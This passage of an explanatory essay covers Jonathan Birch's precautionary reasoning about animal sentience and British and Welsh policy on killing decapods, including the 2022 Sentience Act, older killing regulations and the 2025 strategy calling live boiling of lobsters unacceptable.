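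### Precaution on both sides

Critics also complain that precaution can support opposite actions. Birch discusses school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools was a precaution against infection, but Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued that the precautionary principle required keeping them open, because closure put children at risk of isolation, abuse and lost learning. The British government kept schools open during the lockdown of November 2020 and closed them in January 2021.

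The same thing can happen when we don't know whether a being is sentient. Restricting experiments on insects might prevent suffering but delay a treatment for a disease. Birch warns that if people wrongly attribute sentience to AI systems, campaigns for those systems could draw attention away from animals that do suffer.

He replies that decision-makers should look for a measure proportionate to both risks and, if they can't find one, judge which risk is worse. This largely concedes the critics' point about the bare principle, since "be cautious" doesn't specify which danger to be cautious about. But the criticism is weaker when one precaution imposes little burden and creates no comparable danger, as with killing crabs quickly, which has no known catastrophic risk.

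### From the 2021 review to British kitchens

Britain acted quickly on the 2021 review. Its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all decapods, including the prawns that Birch's later book lists only as investigation priorities.

According to Birch, the Act only requires policy-makers to pay "all due regard" to the welfare of these animals. It does not regulate how a cook kills a lobster. Older laws that bind private citizens and researchers still exclude some of these animals. In 2026, Crustacean Compassion complained on its campaign page *Join the #PodSquad* that the twenty-year-old Animal Welfare Act still excludes decapods, octopuses and squid. The law on animal experiments still excludes decapods, according to PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole*.

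Boiling a lobster alive may have been illegal for years. Regulations on killing animals, made for Wales in 2014 and for England in 2015, forbid anyone to cause an animal avoidable pain, and the relevant part of the English regulations explicitly covers invertebrates. Birch concluded in his 2024 book that live boiling was arguably illegal, but that the law was too ambiguous for a prosecution to be likely. He wanted Parliament to write explicit protection into law.

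The government took a partial step on 22 December 2025, when it published an animal welfare strategy for England that describes live boiling as "not an acceptable killing method". Il Fatto Alimentare's *Benessere animale, stop alla bollitura di aragoste vive in Inghilterra* lists the strategy's three commitments on these animals. The government will publish guidance on which ways of killing decapods comply with existing law, gather evidence on how live decapods, octopuses and squid move through the supply chain, and study how to protect decapods at the critical points in that chain.

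The strategy is a statement of policy, although OKDIARIO reported it as a legal ban. Plant Based News says that the government aims to achieve its goals by 2030, that a ban is not guaranteed, and that it is unclear how officials would enforce one.

Wales followed in 2026, when the Welsh Government told the Animal Law Foundation, a charity, that it does not consider boiling animals alive an acceptable method of slaughter (Neve, *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*). The Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the British, Scottish and Welsh governments, is now reviewing decapod welfare throughout the British supply chain, including how fishers catch, land and handle the animals.

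Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, welcomed the review but argued that it should not delay action on live boiling, where he thinks the science and the law are already clear. His complaint is reasonable, because officials don't need the review to tell cooks to stop boiling crabs alive, even if they may need it to decide how fishers should store and transport the animals.

The governments were still working on the guidance in the summer of 2026. Both call boiling live lobsters unacceptable, and existing regulations arguably forbid it in England and Wales, but no British statute yet bans it by name.
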